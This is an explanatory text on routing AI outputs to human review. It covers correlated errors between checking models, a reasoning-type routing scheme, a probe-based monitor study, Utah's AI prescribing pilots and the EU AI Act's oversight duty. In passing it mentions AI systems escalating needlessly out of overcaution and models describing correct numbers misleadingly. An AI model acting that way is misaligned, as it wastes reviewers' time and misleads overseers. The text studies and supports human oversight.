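A second model can also help flag reports for a person to check. Suppose two models each get 150 of 1,000 causal reports wrong, and the company sends every disagreement to a person. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on only about 22 reports, so the disagreements include about 128 of the first model's 150 errors. If the models share 100 wrong answers, the disagreements include only 50.

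In the second case, the company would also see far fewer disagreements, about 100 instead of 255. Someone who didn't know about the shared errors might think this meant the answers were better. It is therefore worth choosing a second model with different training, or giving it different evidence.

Chang and Chang argue that when all the evidence for a causal claim comes from observation, debate among any number of models can't justify a more precise answer than the bounds allowed by that evidence and the stated assumptions. Ten models discussing the café's sales records might think of more possible causes, but they would need new evidence, such as a repair bill for the coffee machine, to confirm one.

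### Routing by type of reasoning

Chang and Chang's proposed system, TRACE, sorts claims into ten families of reasoning and gives each its own standard. A deductive claim has to be valid, a statistical one needs an adequate sample, and a causal one needs evidence that can support a claim at its level of Pearl's hierarchy. The paper takes apart the argument that schools should fund music lessons because students who take them do better at mathematics:

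| Claim | Type | What would test it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music students score higher | Statistical | Data on enough comparable students | Accept provisionally |
| Funding lessons would raise scores | Causal | Assigning lessons at random | Defer |
| Schools should fund lessons to raise scores | Practical | Comparison with alternatives, such as tutoring | Reject as stated |

A single verdict on the whole argument would not have shown that its first claim may well be true. A deferred verdict also has to list the missing evidence, so that the person who receives the case knows what to look for.

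The verdict covers only how well the evidence supports the claim. Whoever uses the verdict decides what to do, so a school might act on a claim that a hospital would send to a person for review. An incomplete record never counts as approval.

A system can sort a question into the wrong type because wording is a poor guide. "How many customers did the café lose because of the roadworks?" looks like arithmetic because the answer is a number, but that number depends on what would have happened without the roadworks. "Why is the third side 15?" looks like a causal question but is geometry. Chang and Chang recommend that the system defer or ask an outside judge when the stakes are high and the type is doubtful.

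A system that is unsure whether a task is causal can use the company's figures to decide whether to send it for review. Reviewing a causal report gains 70 after the fee, while reviewing a checked geometry answer loses 19.40. If q is the probability that the task is causal, review is worth the fee when 70q is greater than 19.40 × (1 − q), which is when q is above about 22%. A system that reviews only the tasks it considers more likely causal than not would miss the worthwhile reviews where q is between about 22% and 50%.

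Chang and Chang illustrate TRACE with examples and leave testing to future work, so nobody knows how often a model would sort claims correctly or how much the sorting would improve decisions.

### Splitting mixed tasks

Many real tasks belong to more than one family. A report on the café might state that sales fell 34% from February to March because of roadworks. A program can recompute the percentage, but a person needs to check the reason. Sending the whole report to a reviewer wastes their time on arithmetic, while accepting it because the arithmetic is right leaves the causal claim unchecked.

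*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that separates factual statements from conclusions while a model analyses data. The software automatically records which data each number came from. The model must link each factual statement to a computed value and list the premises of every conclusion it draws from those statements. A program can then check the numbers while a reviewer checks the conclusions.

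The researchers split the answers into single claims and checked each against the recorded evidence. The evidence supported 87.61% of the claims from their small model, compared with 78.52% of those from GPT-5.4 working as an ordinary data-analysis agent. The comparison favours a system designed to record its evidence, but the small model's answers also scored slightly higher overall.

A link doesn't make a claim true, because the model can still describe a correctly computed number in a misleading way. Jin, Yang and colleagues leave it to a later judge or auditor to notice this. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "sales fell after the road closed" supports "sales fell because the road closed".

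### Routing by open-endedness

Routing tasks by how open-ended they are would be simpler than working out what type of reasoning each one needs. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) suggests using open-endedness to decide when to monitor a model. The study tested two ways of detecting when Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, was repeating itself or drifting off the subject. One was to ask the same model to assess its recent steps, which took about 11% of the running time. The other was a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal numbers and needs almost no extra computation. When either method detected a problem, the software added advice to the prompt.

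The table gives the change in quality, divided by the typical spread between runs:

| Task | Kind | Model as monitor | Probe as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | No agreed solution | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | No agreed solution | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a startup | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
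| Designing an algorithm | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

Khan and Khan conclude that monitoring helps on tasks without a clear end point and is neutral or harmful on structured ones, so they propose turning it on only for tasks without a clear end point. But their figures for individual tasks don't support this conclusion. Averaged over the two structured tasks, those figures give an effect of +0.37 for the probe and −0.03 for the model, while the paper's summary by category reports 0.00 and −0.29.

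The results are also very noisy. With three runs per condition, the standard error of an effect is about 0.8, so only the probe's result on the liar paradox stands out from the noise. The model also graded its own work. In several experiments, the monitor never intervened, yet quality matched or exceeded the unmonitored runs. Khan and Khan call the work a feasibility study, and it doesn't yet give a good reason to send tasks to a stronger check or a person just because they are open-ended, especially since some open-ended tasks, such as Lean proofs, are easy to check.

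### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing a combination of routing, escalation and human review on real patients. In a one-year pilot that runs until October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health can diagnose acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from an approved list.

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It can't prescribe pills. It must also escalate cases when the records don't match or any safety concern arises, and patients can ask for a human at any point. The office writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

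Human review is heaviest at the start. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different details from the state office, perhaps because the office's page describes such pilots in general:

| Stage | Utah Office of AI Policy | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | Two physicians check every prescription | A physician checks every prescription, for 100 patients |
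| Review afterwards | Weekly | Daily, for 500 patients |
| Long-term sampling | Monthly, at least 10% of cases | Weekly, a sample of cases |

The office requires at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI before the system can leave the first stage. The system must also not have missed any rule that should have stopped it. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing everything.

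Utah sets a stricter standard for another company, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance. It requires more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

These stages can detect common faults but may miss rare ones. If one patient in 100 gets an unsuitable prescription, there is a 37% chance that a stage of 100 patients will include no such case. Later sampling is even less likely to catch one. At the same fault rate, physicians who check 50 of 500 prescriptions and recognise 60% of the faulty ones they see would have only about a 26% chance of finding any. Later reviews also come too late for the patient concerned, which matters more for a drug whose harm is hard to undo than for an acne cream. Utah's office says it is less willing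 to test uses where errors do more harm or are harder to reverse.

Evidence is still limited from an older pilot in which a Doctronic system renews existing prescriptions. An early update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but physicians were still approving every request and the office had no robust evidence of benefits. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the pilot in April, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that found meaningful safeguards but called for independent evaluation.

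### Reviewers who agree too easily

Agreement with physicians is a convenient measure but, as with model judges, it doesn't measure accuracy directly. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the clinicians and the system may make some of the same mistakes.

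Agreement also rises if physicians stop looking closely. A physician who approves everything would produce 100% agreement, and the system would move to the next stage. This is a real risk, because Park and colleagues found that people notice fewer errors in confidently worded reasoning. Physicians could reduce it by choosing a treatment before they see the system's choice.

The company with the causal reports could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding reports with known errors to the queue. The review is worth paying for if they catch six in ten, but not if they catch one in ten. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including missing causes, or the test will overstate how many real errors the reviewers catch.

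The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because better models can make errors that are harder to spot. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 7.5%, but reviewers catch only 20% of its errors. A review now saves 15, which is less than it costs. If the company stops reviewing, 7.5% of the reports it sends out will be wrong, compared with 6% under the old model with review.

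Overload has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors when reading 50 reports a day, but only 10% when reading 200. If 15% of reports contain an error, the reviewer catches 4.5 errors a day when reading 50 reports and 3 when reading 200. Sending more reports to review would then let more errors through. When reviewers' time is limited, the company should rank reports by the expected saving from review and send only as many as reviewers can read carefully. Overcautious systems add to reviewers' workload. Utah's slides describe Doctronic's overcaution as good, and it probably is for patients, but every needless escalation takes up a physician's time.

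### The duty of human oversight in the EU

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

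These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in eight listed areas of use. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment didn't change the oversight duty for the eight areas. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

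The Act sorts systems by their use, not by how easily someone can check their answers. Its list includes systems that evaluate students' learning, so a program that marks geometry exams would probably need human oversight, while the café owner can ask about March without any. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from serious harm, since a wrong mark can affect a student's future. But oversight is much easier for some systems than for others. A teacher who doubts a mark can recalculate the triangle's area in a minute. A manager overseeing a system that ranks job applicants, which is also on the list, can't find out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.
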